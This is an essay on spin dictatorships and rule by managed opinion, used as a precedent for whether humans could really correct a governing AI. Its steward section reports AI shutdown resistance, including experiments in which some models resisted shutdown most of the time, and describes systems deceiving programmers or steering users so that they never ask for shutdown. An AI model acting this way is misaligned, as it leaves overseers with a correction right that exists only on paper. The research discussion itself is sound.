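# Spin dictatorships as precedents for AI rule that people could correct only on paper

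## Rule by managed opinion, and the question it raises about AI

Singapore has held regular parliamentary elections since independence in 1965, and the People's Action Party has won every one. Opposition parties ran, but the party took more than 89 percent of the seats in each of the thirteen elections up to 2020, first under Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister until 1990, and then under his successors. By 2015 Amnesty International counted a single prisoner of conscience in the country, a sixteen-year-old blogger who had posted an obscene cartoon. Lee once asked a critical journalist, "do I need to be a dictator when I can win, hands down?" The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman quote the remark in *Fear and Spin*, the opening chapter of their book *Spin Dictators* (2022), and observe that one can recognise a modern dictator by the fact that he wins hands down every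 time.

Spin dictators keep elections, courts and a few critical newspapers, and hold power mainly by managing what citizens believe about their rulers. Their record bears on whether people who let a very capable AI govern, but kept the right to dismiss it, could use that right in practice.

### Spin, fear, unfair contests and plebiscites

Guriev and Treisman coined the term "spin dictatorship" for rule that survives by convincing citizens that the ruler is competent, with little open violence. They had earlier called it informational autocracy. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they write that citizens of such a regime believe "rationally but incorrectly" that their leaders are able and public-spirited. These citizens draw sensible conclusions from the evidence that reaches them, but the ruler has tampered with that evidence.

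A fear dictatorship, by contrast, survives by open repression meant to frighten people. Francisco Franco's Spain had a special sentence, strangulation with press coverage, for executions he wanted people to hear about. A spin dictator hides violence or does without it, because a visible killing damages the image of capable government that he depends on.

Guriev and Treisman use a rule of thumb to classify dictators. A leader is a spin dictator if the country is not a democracy, at least one opposition party runs in national elections, a few media outlets criticise the government every year, and the state kills fewer than ten people a year for political reasons and never holds 1,000 political prisoners. A fear dictator permits little or no media criticism in at least one year and exceeds at least one of the two limits on violence. Of the dictators they classified between 1946 and 2015, 29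 percent fit neither description. Spin dictators have become far more common since the 1970s. The boundaries between types of government are not sharp. Silvio Berlusconi's Italy shared some of the habits of spin dictatorships although it was a democracy, and dictators can move from one type to the other. In an interview with Laczó, *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool*, Treisman said Vladimir Putin moved from spin to fear between 2018 and 2022, and described such reversions as desperate measures.

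Competitive authoritarianism, a related idea with a different focus, describes undemocratic regimes in which the opposition can challenge the incumbents and sometimes oust them. The political scientists Levitsky and Way (2002) introduced the idea in *Elections Without Democracy*, and in their later book, *Competitive Authoritarianism*, they call the contest "real but unfair". It is real because opposition parties campaign openly and treat elections as the main route to power. It is unfair because the incumbent abuses the state so heavily that the regime fails at least one of three tests of democracy: free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field. The unfairness need not involve fraud. In Botswana, for example, the voting and counting were reasonably clean, but the ruling party had far better access to money and the media.

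Alberto Fujimori's Peru and Mahathir Mohamad's Malaysia count as both spin dictatorships and competitive authoritarian regimes. The two categories don't always overlap, because Guriev and Treisman classify regimes by the ruler's methods, while Levitsky and Way classify them by how competitive their elections are. Guriev and Treisman count Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan as a spin dictator, but Levitsky and Way class his country as fully authoritarian, meaning that elections do not decide who governs. Zimbabwe had real electoral competition, which its government fought with intimidation and violence. Whether a vote can remove a ruler is therefore a separate question from whether the voters' opinions are their own.

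A plebiscite is a yes-or-no vote that a ruler calls to have his power or plans approved. Plebiscites date back to revolutionary France, and Napoleon and Napoleon III both relied on them. *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (Penadés and Velasco, 2023) defines them by the executive's control over both the question and the timing. Even in a dictatorship, people expect elections to be held regularly and to offer some alternative, but a plebiscite need do neither. A huge "yes" vote can help the ruler even if nobody quite believes it, because opponents can no longer tell how many others share their view. People then have reason to hide what they think and feign support, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. When Augusto Pinochet asked Chileans to endorse his rule in 1978, his opponents saw this danger and secretly distributed leaflets urging people not to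 say yes when they meant no. Either type of dictator may use plebiscites, but *Authoritarian personalism, institutional constraints, and plebiscitary rule* (Penadés and Velasco-Monje, 2024) reserves the phrase "plebiscitary rule" for regimes that make plebiscites an institution and hold them often.

### Six techniques

Guriev and Treisman divide any modern society into an informed elite and a general public. The informed elite is a minority with higher education, media skills and contacts abroad, who can see how well the ruler performs and could tell everyone else. They are hard to fool but too few to remove a ruler alone, so the ruler's main task is to keep what they know from reaching the majority. Six techniques recur in the research on such regimes.

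1. Buying or silencing the informed elite: the ruler pays critics, hires them or makes dissent expensive, as when pro-government television networks in Russia and Kazakhstan recruited talented graduates.
2. Capturing the media: he brings nominally independent outlets under his influence through ownership, advertising money or regulation, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary when he starved critical radio stations of state advertising and left them open to takeover by his allies.
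3. Hiding censorship or drowning critics in noise: he tolerates critical outlets with small audiences, disguises the pressure on large ones and uses trolls and hackers to disrupt the opposition online.
4. Claiming competence and shifting blame: he takes credit for good times, lucky ones included, and blames foreign enemies or the world economy for bad ones.
5. Staging votes so that victory looks inevitable: he holds elections and plebiscites on terms that produce very large margins, and opponents conclude that organising is pointless.
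6. Using courts and ordinary law against challengers: he pursues rivals for tax offences, libel or corruption instead of for their politics, as Mahathir did when he imprisoned Anwar Ibrahim on corruption and sodomy charges.

Where these techniques work, the ruler may be truly popular. According to Guriev and Treisman, most experts accept that Putin, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey had real public support for long periods. Popularity can fall, though, so a careful ruler uses it while he has it. He wins a landslide, claims a mandate, and then rewrites the constitution, fills the courts with loyalists and redraws the voting districts, so that he has other protection by the time opinion turns against him.

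### The steward and the right to correct it

Aristotle described a tyrant who ruled without terror by posing as "a steward and a king" who governed for everyone's benefit. Some thinking about advanced AI seriously considers a ruler that would really be such a steward. Here, a steward means a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person or human institution in most fields, that governs or guides human civilisation on humanity's behalf. No such system exists. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) specifies a limited version to test it against political theory. In this version, a constitution confines the AI to a defined task, such as watching for threats to human survival. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must reauthorise it at intervals.

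The correction right is the legal and technical power of humans to change, overrule or dismiss the steward. It depends on what AI researchers call corrigibility, which means that the AI accepts correction or shutdown by its human overseers and does not work against it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the term its standard four-part definition in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' power to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

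The ban on manipulation is needed because a system can have the same incentive to deceive its programmers as to physically block its shutdown button. Suppose the system expects value v if it keeps running and c if someone presses the button. An action that lowers the probability of a press by δ is then worth δ(v − c) to the system, minus any value it expects to lose by taking the action. If v is sufficiently larger than c, the action is worthwhile for the system, whether it involves deception or physical force. Soares and colleagues doubt that a penalty for deception would solve the problem. The system would still gain from changing its programmers' beliefs, and the penalty would only encourage it to look for ways of doing so that fall outside the official definition of deception.

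Researchers disagree about how often real systems would have such an incentive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case for shutdown resistance relies on unstated assumptions about an AI's goals. In his view, an agent with many goals, including respect for human preferences, need not put its own survival first. He also doubts that the experiments show much. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. These experiments test whether a model obeys a shutdown order it has received. Thorstad's argument does not address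 the wider ban on manipulation and deception, and even if his doubts are sound, they do not settle whether people would give the order when they should.

That gap matters because people's right to correct their ruler can fail through abolition, defiance or disuse. With abolition, the ruler takes the right away, for instance by cancelling elections. With defiance, people use the right, but the ruler ignores or falsifies the result. Fraud in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004 came to about a tenth of the vote, which Levitsky and Way judge was enough to change the outcome. With disuse, the ruler would step down if he lost, but he keeps winning because he shapes the opinions that decide the vote. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine doing the equivalent of each: keeping people away from its shutdown button, disabling the code behind the button, or talking its programmers out of pressing it.

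A correction right is nominal only when the ruler would honour it if people used it, but whether they use it depends on opinions the ruler shapes. Human rulers are seldom a pure case, since most of them also make the rules of political competition unfair. A nominal right is also hard to detect because it involves no event that people can protest against, such as a cancelled election or a stolen count. From outside, the situation looks just like that of a contented people whose ruler deserves to stay.

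*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the distinction a mathematical form. Its example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a user in conversation. The chatbot could open a new window after the user asks to stop, or it could steer the conversation so that the user never asks. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 that the system shuts down. The system is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" means that the request is made regardless of what would normally determine whether the human makes it. A chatbot that steers the conversation can meet this condition, so the paper adds a second one, vigilance, which requires the human to request shutdown whenever letting the system continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. That value is calculated from what the system will actually do, given the information the human has, so a person whom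 propaganda has misled into keeping a harmful system is not vigilant. A right to correct an AI is only nominal when the system is obedient but the human is not vigilant.

A system could also make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would be right not to switch it off. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with caution, the requirement that shutting the system down must not, on average, leave people below an acceptable level of welfare. They prove that a system with all three properties keeps people at or above that level in expectation. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the system to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which caution has already made acceptable. Even with this guarantee, an AI could cure cancer, manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and still satisfy all three conditions, provided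 that the good outweighed the harm.

Rost raises a similar worry without assuming any manipulation. He writes that formal authorisation "becomes nominal when the governed cannot meaningfully contest the governor's conduct". This use of "nominal" is broader, since it also covers people who cannot follow what their governor is doing even though nobody has misled them.

The comparison between spin dictators and a steward has an obvious weakness. The rulers whom Guriev and Treisman describe were selfish and often governed badly, and they managed opinion to hide it. A steward is assumed to be neither selfish nor incompetent, so it would have less to hide, and a public that thought well of it might be correct. Guriev and Treisman's later wording leaves room for that case. Their 2019 article has citizens believing "incorrectly" in the ruler's competence, while *A theory of informational autocracy*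 (2020) has the dictator convincing them of it "rightly or wrongly". How much these regimes can teach about a steward depends on whether they became hard to correct because of their rulers' motives and failings, or because the rulers controlled what everyone else knew.

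## Formal models: how a ruler can survive on belief alone

Economists who model rule by managed opinion can vary how good a ruler is separately from how far he controls what people know about him, though the two are nearly always mixed in real history. Their models usually assume that citizens reason correctly from whatever evidence reaches them. This is generous to the citizens, but a ruler's survival would need no theory if people believed everything they heard. The models try to explain how he could survive among people who know that he has every reason to lie.

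### A ruler whose quality only a few can see

Guriev and Treisman set out the model behind their theory in *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015) and published a later version in 2020. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. The ruler and the informed elite know which, but the general public knows only that a share θ̄ of possible rulers are competent. The economy then has a good or a bad year, depending partly on luck, and good years are more common under a competent ruler.

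The ruler divides national income Y so that Y = C + P + X + R, where C is what the public consumes, including public services, P is spending on propaganda, X is spending on censorship, and R is payments for the elite's silence. People see C but none of the other amounts. When they are poor, they cannot tell whether the country had a bad year or the ruler diverted the money.

Citizens judge the ruler by three signals:

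1. Their own living standards, C.
2. Propaganda, which always carries the message that the leader is competent and either convinces people or does not. A competent ruler convinces them at no cost. An incompetent one has to fake the evidence, and he succeeds with probability P/P̂, where P̂ is the price of certain success. Faking can include picking a quarrel with a foreign power so that he has someone to blame.
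3. Messages from the elite. Those who have not taken the ruler's money tell the public that he is incompetent, and censorship blocks some of what they send.

A revolt leaves each citizen worse off by K, and a competent ruler is worth β more to each of them than an incompetent one. Citizens keep the ruler if, given all they have seen, the probability that he is competent is at least θ̄ − K/β, where θ̄ is the share of possible rulers who are competent. If that share is half and K is a tenth of β, citizens will tolerate any ruler they think at least 40 percent likely to be competent. If propaganda fails or even one message from the elite gets through, citizens learn that the ruler is incompetent and overthrow him. Otherwise, they keep him as long as living standards reach a certain minimum.

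An incompetent ruler survives by making a good year look like a bad one. People accept the living standards of a bad year because competent rulers have bad years too. When an incompetent ruler has a good year, he gives people only a bad year's living standards and spends the difference on manipulation, so they think he is a competent ruler having a bad year. If he has a bad year, he has nothing to spare for manipulation and he falls.

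Surviving in this way can improve a ruler's reputation. Suppose people think a new ruler is 50 percent likely to be competent, and competent rulers have a bad year 40 percent of the time. Incompetent rulers have a good year half the time, and their manipulation then works 40 percent of the time, so 20 percent of the time they look like competent rulers having a bad year. People who see low living standards and hear nothing damaging should raise their estimate to 67 percent, and to 80 percent after a second such year, although living standards have not improved. But an incompetent ruler gets through both years only one time in 25, so four in five of the rulers who earn this reputation are competent. If manipulation worked much better, people would know that too, and they would think less of the ruler after each year of low living standards until they removed him.

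### What the ruler's money buys

Let x be the share of critical messages that censors block, a the share of elite groups that the ruler has bought, and L the probability that his propaganda convinces. An incompetent ruler who keeps living standards at the minimum survives with probability

[1 − (1 − x)(1 − a)] × L.

The bracket is the chance that no damaging message reaches the public. Because the two parts multiply, propaganda complements both censorship and co-optation, so each helps the ruler more when there is more of the other. If L is 0.5 and the ruler has bought nobody, blocking another ten percent of critical messages adds five points to his chance of survival. If L is 0.8, it adds eight. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes, since both keep the elite's knowledge from the public. With L at 0.5 and half the elite already bought, the same extra censorship adds only 2.5 points.

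An elite group stays silent if the ruler pays it as much as it gives up. That amount is the benefit of a better ruler multiplied by the chance that the group's message would bring down the current one. Many small groups are cheaper to buy than a few large ones, because each group's message is less likely to be decisive. Splitting the same elite into ten groups instead of five roughly halves the total bill. Better propaganda raises the price of silence. If the propaganda fails, the ruler falls whatever the group says, so the group's message matters only when the propaganda works.

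This can leave similar countries in different stable situations. If a few groups defect, the ruler spends the money he saves on more censorship and propaganda. The extra censorship discourages other groups from speaking out, but the extra propaganda gives them more reason to. If the second effect is stronger, they all defect. Guriev and Treisman contrast Morocco, whose monarchy has long preferred patronage, with Iran, which had the world's strictest limits on internet content. Where both situations are possible, the ruler is safer buying the elite than censoring it. For one set of costs they plot, with a spare budget of half the price of fully convincing propaganda, he survives a good year 14 percent of the time if he buys the elite and 6 percent if he censors it.

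A larger elite costs more to bribe and probably more to censor, and propaganda cannot replace bribes or censorship because one honest message is enough to undo its effect. In the published version, Guriev and Treisman find that informational autocracy displaces violent dictatorship once the elite is large enough, and gives way to democracy when the elite is too large to bribe or censor. Their plain-language summary, *Information Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019), adds another factor, the state's advantage over independent media in reaching the public. At middling levels of development, either democracy or informational autocracy is possible, and this advantage determines which occurs. The argument assumes that the elite knows more than the public and thinks worse of the ruler. In Gallup's polling, the highly educated are indeed more critical in many authoritarian states.

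Police are the ruler's remaining instrument. Spending on them raises K, the cost of revolt, so people will tolerate a ruler they think less of. In the model, he uses force against the public only as a last resort, when bribes, censorship and propaganda are not enough to keep him in power. This result depends heavily on the assumption that force is expensive. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that a ruler who could cheaply make revolt pointless would always do so and never use the other instruments.

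Some of the other results also depend on the model's assumptions. In the basic model, nobody can convincingly accuse a competent ruler of incompetence, so any criticism that reaches the public brings the ruler down. Real critics are sometimes wrong, and rulers exploit this. When Guriev and Treisman allow signals to be wrong, one good signal is sometimes enough for people to keep the ruler, and propaganda and censorship can then substitute for each other. If some members of the elite have stronger scruples than others, the ruler may buy off the less scrupulous and censor the rest, which makes co-optation and censorship complements.

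In this model, only incompetent rulers spend money on propaganda, censorship or bribes, which supports the view that an able ruler would not need to manipulate people. But rulers in the basic model differ only in competence, so it leaves out an able ruler whose aims differ from his people's. One extension comes closer by letting rulers take part of national income for themselves. In that version, the competent ruler takes more than the incompetent one, who has to spend much of what he diverts on staying in power.

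### How much lying rational citizens accept

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies more generally how far someone can change a rational person's decision just by choosing what that person finds out. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks guilt is 30 percent likely and convicts only if it is at least as likely as innocence. Suppose the prosecutor commissions an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows only 30 percent are guilty and knows exactly how the investigation works.

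The same reasoning applies to a ruler. Suppose that after some disappointing years citizens think he is competent with probability 0.4, and will keep him only if that belief reaches 0.5. If they learn nothing more, they remove him. If state media always tell the truth, citizens keep him 40 percent of the time. If state media report success whatever happens, the reports carry no information and citizens remove him.

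He does best in between. Let the media always report success when he is competent, and with probability b when he is not. After a report of success, the probability that he is competent is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6b),

which is at least 0.5 as long as b is no more than two thirds. If he lies exactly that often, people keep him with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. He has doubled his chances without deceiving anyone about his methods.

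No reporting rule can do better. Rational citizens' beliefs may change with the news, but on average they must equal the starting belief of 0.4. The ruler needs a belief of at least 0.5 to stay in power, so he can survive at most 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, of the time. In the remaining 20 percent, belief drops to zero and citizens remove him. Half the rulers whom citizens keep are incompetent, and the citizens know this. They make the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, exactly as often as if they had ignored the news and removed every ruler, so only the ruler benefits from the news.

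The model can also include an independent source, such as a newspaper, that exposes an incompetent ruler with probability s and never accuses a competent one. People then keep the ruler with probability equal to the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.6s.

| Chance that the source exposes an incompetent ruler (s) | How often state media can lie for an unexposed incompetent ruler | Chance that people keep the ruler |
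|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 80% |
| 33% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

Exposure up to one third does not reduce the ruler's chances of staying in power. When the newspaper has found no scandal, people trust him slightly more, and he uses up this extra trust by lying more often. More exposure reduces his chances only once he is already lying all the time. A weak critical press can therefore operate openly without making him any easier to remove, and when it reports no scandal, people find the state's reports more credible. This gives him a reason to tolerate critical outlets with small audiences, besides the good impression they make abroad.

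The calculation assumes that the ruler can commit to a reporting rule before he knows what there is to report, and that people know the rule. Without commitment, a ruler who has just failed would always want the media to report success, citizens would expect it, and the reports would persuade nobody. In Guriev and Treisman's model, the ruler instead learns his type first and then spends whatever amount helps him most.

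In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin calculate how much commitment the ruler needs. Suppose that with probability p he can secretly override the rule and order a favourable report. If citizens' belief starts at 0.4, his chance of staying remains 80 percent as long as p is no more than two thirds, because he can make the rest of the coverage more honest to compensate. Above two thirds, persuasion fails altogether. Egorov and Sonin find commitment a reasonable assumption for media control, since dictators slant the news by appointing biased editors and setting up censorship offices rather than by editing it in real time.

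### Losing the audience

The propaganda that works best for a ruler leaves citizens no better off than no news at all, so they have no reason to follow it if doing so takes even a little effort. A ruler who wants an audience therefore has to make the news somewhat useful to them. In Egorov and Sonin's version, if the effort of following the news equals a tenth of the value of a correct decision, the ruler can lie in only half the cases where he is incompetent, and his chance of staying in power falls from 80 to 70 percent.

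In *Government Control of the Media* (2008, journal version 2014), Gehlbach and Sonin built a fuller model around this constraint. A government wants citizens to do something, such as turn out for a rally, that benefits them only under some conditions. Suppose they give up 1 to take part and get back 2.4 if conditions are good, which happens 40 percent of the time. The expected return is 0.96, so without news people stay at home. If everyone had to watch state television, it could report bad conditions as good 93 percent of the time and viewers would still act on the report. But people differ in how much their time is worth, and more of them switch off as the bias increases. The government therefore does best by reporting bad conditions as good only about 13 percent of the time.

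Advertising gives the government a further reason to limit bias, because when viewers leave, it loses revenue or has to compensate a private owner for the loss. A larger advertising market therefore reduces bias as long as ownership stays the same. But it also makes a private station more expensive to influence and more tempting to seize. After a seizure, the government no longer has to pay the owner for bias and can keep the advertising money, so bias jumps. Gehlbach and Sonin use this to help explain why Russian media lost independence under Putin while the advertising market was growing fast. Their other explanation is that Putin relied more than Boris Yeltsin had on mobilising the public.

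How much this protects citizens depends on what they do when they stop watching. In Gehlbach and Sonin's model, people who do not watch stay at home, which the government wants to avoid. A ruler who stays in office unless citizens act against him has less to fear from citizens who stop watching, as long as they do not turn to his critics instead.

### Losing sight of the country

Censorship can also keep information from the ruler himself. In a 2009 model by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, a dictator needs his officials to work well. Free media help him see which of them are failing, but also tell the public about his own failures. A dictator with plenty of oil can tolerate bad administration and censors heavily, while one without oil needs competent officials and has to allow more press freedom. Egorov and Sonin report that, as the model predicts, more oil goes with less media freedom among dictatorships,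 but not among democracies.

Secret police and loyal advisers are a poor replacement for a free press. In another of Egorov and Sonin's examples, an adviser tells the ruler whether a challenge to him is serious. Suppose half of all challenges are weak. An adviser who recognises only 20 percent of the weak ones will side with the challengers for a bribe worth 80 percent of the punishment for failed treason. One who recognises 90 percent will do it for a bribe worth 10 percent, because he can be much surer that the challenge will succeed. Nervous rulers therefore choose mediocre advisers and learn less. Egorov and Sonin cite Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he apparently ordered on poor intelligence about both armies.

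In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a related problem, the "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania is the standard example. In December 1989 he was visibly shocked when a crowd assembled by party officials jeered his speech, and he was executed four days later.

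In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) question whether fear always has this effect. In their model, a popular ruler always receives public displays of support, and an unpopular one receives them with probability q, which rises with repression. Neither the ruler nor the opposition can see how popular he really is. He can pay to mobilise his security forces, which makes him safe, or save the money and hope that the support is real. The opposition can pay to challenge him, and it wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

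Suppose the ruler is popular with probability 0.4 and the burden of mounting a challenge is half the value of holding power. After a display of support, the opposition will not challenge him if it thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to be popular. By the same arithmetic as for propaganda, this holds as long as the level of repression, q, is no more than two thirds. Up to that level the ruler faces no dilemma, because the display is believable enough to deter a challenge. Above it, he may mobilise supporters for nothing or fail to mobilise them when he should have. In very repressive states mobilising is easy, so he always does it. At moderate levels of repression he may gamble, as Ceauşescu did.

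A partly rigged election can ease the dilemma. Suppose q is 0.9. A ruler who sees applause and does not mobilise survives 43 percent of the time. If he also holds an election that he always wins when he is popular and wins 74 percent of the time when he is not, a victory is just convincing enough to keep the opposition at home, and his chance of survival rises to 85 percent. He must be able to lose the election, because otherwise winning would not be evidence that he is popular. The election helps him by changing what his opponents believe. It does not warn him in time, because in the model he decides whether to mobilise before he sees the result. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that a ruler who loses such a vote falls, and they cite Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland.

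In an earlier version with the same title, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) argued that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship. The 2024 version is more cautious and more convincing, because it keeps the dilemma for all but the least repressive regimes and shows only how elections soften it.

Neither version refutes Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, whose dictator lacks information about his officials rather than his popularity. An election may show that people are unhappy without showing which ministry has failed. In an earlier model by Gehlbach and the same three co-authors, *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021), the government limits its censorship so that it stays informed itself. A spin dictator uses little open violence, so on the 2024 argument he should have less trouble than Ceauşescu in finding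 out what people think. But he helped to form those opinions, so even an accurate poll can give him little information about how well he governs. Polls can also be wrong, as Fidesz, the Hungarian ruling party, found in 2026.

These models differ on whether spin replaces fear or works alongside it. Guriev and Treisman treat manipulation mainly as a cheaper alternative to violence, but Gitmez and Sonin (2023) argue that the two reinforce each other, because people who face harsher punishment for opposition need less persuading. In the worked example, if fear lowers the level of belief people need to tolerate the ruler from 0.5 to 0.45, his chance of staying rises from 80 to 89 percent. Gehlbach and colleagues find that either relationship is possible. If building a repressive state is moderately difficult, a ruler who can manage elections chooses more repression than one who cannot, but he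 may choose less if building one is easy.

### Do citizens reason like this?

Some evidence fits the rational account. Guriev and Treisman cite Russian polling by the Levada Center in which 69 percent of respondents got their national news mostly from state television, although 70 percent of Russians used the internet at least monthly. Only 21 percent thought television gave a full and objective picture, but another 46 percent thought they could get a lot of useful and objective information from it. People who know a source is slanted, discount what it reports and keep using it behave much as the models assume. But people who discount too little, or who watch from habit, could give the same answers, so the polling does not show that viewers correct for the bias by the right amount.

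The difference matters because the 80 percent ceiling in the worked example depends on citizens knowing how often the media lie. Suppose state media always report success, but people think they do so only a third of the time when the ruler is incompetent. After each report, they will think he is 67 percent likely to be competent, so they will never remove him. Overestimating how often the media lie hurts the ruler. If people put the rate above two thirds, even accurate good news will not save him. A ruler could therefore do better or worse than the rational model predicts.

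In China, John Kennedy found in 2009 that educated citizens supported the government more, although the most educated resisted its messages better, according to the review *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026). This is a problem for models in which knowledge exposes bad rulers, because they imply that support should fall as education rises. An older theory by Barbara Geddes and John Zaller explains the pattern. Propaganda works only on people who both receive a message and accept it. Schooling makes people more likely to follow political news but also better at arguing with it, so those with a middling education may be the easiest to persuade. If they are right, the informed elite is smaller than the educated class, and a country could expand its schools for some time before its ruler became easier to remove. The models also leave out propaganda that stirs emotion, which Huang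 and Chen distinguish from propaganda that informs.

Other researchers doubt that propaganda needs to persuade. Haifeng Huang argued in 2015 that its purpose may be to signal strength, and Lisa Wedeen's work on authoritarian rule suggests the same. A regime that can cover a city in slogans and make everyone listen to them shows that it has money, organisation and obedient officials. People may find the slogans ridiculous and still conclude that the regime could crush a protest. Huang and Chen write that such crude propaganda can deter dissent even while it alienates its audience.

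The two theories differ on whether a ruler should hide his spending on propaganda. In Guriev and Treisman's model he has to, because only an incompetent ruler needs to fake anything. A ruler who is signalling strength wants everyone to see how much he can afford. Propaganda meant to persuade also has to be believable, whereas propaganda meant to signal strength may work better if it is absurd, because getting people to repeat an absurd claim shows more control than getting them to repeat a plausible one.

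They also give different reasons why people might not use a right to remove their ruler. Citizens he has persuaded do not want to remove him, while those he has intimidated may want to but think it hopeless. A secret ballot should help intimidated citizens much more than persuaded ones, since it lets the intimidated oppose the ruler at little personal risk, at least if they expect an honest count. Most real regimes probably have both kinds of citizens. Huang and Chen stress that governments usually mix several kinds of propaganda, and that their citizens also see critical messages.

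## Cross-country data: has manipulation replaced violence?

If dictators turn to manipulation because it has fewer drawbacks for them than violence, they should have become less violent as it spread. Guriev and Treisman tested this by building a dataset called Authoritarian Control Techniques. It covers leaders who first came to power after 1945 and ruled a nondemocracy for at least five years in a row. They counted a country as a nondemocracy if it scored below 6 on the Polity project's scale of governments, which runs from −10 to +10.

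### Killings and prisoners

Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, newspapers and the findings of truth commissions, to estimate how many people each government killed for political reasons up to 2015. They counted executions, assassinations, the shooting of unarmed protesters and every death of a political prisoner in custody, even where the authorities blamed natural causes. They left out deaths in fighting between two armed sides. When sources gave a range, they took the midpoint, and they averaged the deaths over each leader's years in office. They counted as a political prisoner anyone the state held for more than a few hours over nonviolent politics. Complete yearly totals of these prisoners did not exist, so they used the figure from each leader's worst year.

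The table groups leaders by the decade in which they took power. The earlier decade varies because Guriev and Treisman report different decades for different measures.

| Share of leaders who | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| had more than ten political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
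| held more than 100 political prisoners in their worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| faced allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| first came to power through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The 2000s group contains only 32 leaders, so the 28 percent with more than ten killings a year are nine people. Still, a few mistakes would not erase the difference from the 1980s group. The two would match only if eleven of the other 23 leaders had also exceeded ten killings a year without the sources showing it.

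The fall becomes steeper when Guriev and Treisman leave out leaders whose rule overlapped with a civil war or major insurgency, so fewer civil wars do not explain it. Among leaders who served no more than ten years, again leaving out civil wars, the share with more than ten killings a year fell from 61 percent for the 1970s group to 17 percent for the 2000s group, so the fall does not arise because recent leaders have had less time to commit atrocities. Guriev and Treisman report this second check for killings, but it matters more for the prisoner figures, which use each leader's worst year, because a leader who took office in 2005 had only about a decade in which that year could occur.

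The five-year minimum could distort the trend. If visible brutality has become more dangerous to the rulers who use it, as Guriev and Treisman believe, brutal rulers would more often fall before their fifth year and drop out of the data. The remaining rulers would look milder even if new rulers were as ready to kill as ever. The minimum also excludes rulers who tried manipulation and quickly failed, so the data can't be used to calculate how often any method succeeds.

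It is unclear how dangerous visible brutality is to the governments that use it. Guriev and Treisman cite a 2014 study by Sutton, Butcher and Svensson of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's response to unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. The killings mobilised more opposition in 30 percent of cases and led members of the security forces to defect in 17 percent, so in more than half the cases they did neither.

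Violence seems to make losing office more dangerous for a dictator. Among dictators who left power between 1946 and 2013, those with no recorded political killings had a 36 percent chance of exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 86 percent for those responsible for more than 10,000 killings a year. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a ruler who has avoided bloodshed risks less by accepting defeat.

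### Better monitoring and better hiding

Human rights groups and journalists now watch more countries more closely than they did in the 1970s, so they probably catch a larger share of killings. Guriev and Treisman conclude that violence may therefore have fallen more than the records show. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, made a similar argument about human rights scores based on reports by bodies such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Those scores showed no improvement over 35 years, which Fariss attributed to monitors searching harder and classing more acts as abuse. After adjusting for this in a statistical model, he found that human rights had improved.

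Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that Fariss's model gave heavy weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. The model still produced the same improvement when they replaced the data on common abuses with random numbers, but the improvement vanished when they let every type of abuse influence the scores equally. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that if monitors have raised their standards, categories that aren't adjusted for that change will hide real progress.

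Guriev and Treisman count deaths and prisoners instead of grading countries, so this dispute affects their figures less. But their own theory implies another bias. If modern dictators are better at hiding violence, the recorded numbers will fall further than the real ones. Better monitoring pushes the recorded numbers up, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

A government can disguise a handful of deaths more easily than thousands, so the evidence is firmest for killing on a large scale. The share of nondemocracies where the state was carrying out a mass killing peaked at 33 percent in 1992 and had dropped to 12 percent by 2013. A mass killing here means the intentional killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants. The evidence is weaker around ten deaths a year, where Guriev and Treisman separate spin dictators from fear dictators. They rely on their data only to distinguish countries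 whose violence differs by orders of magnitude.

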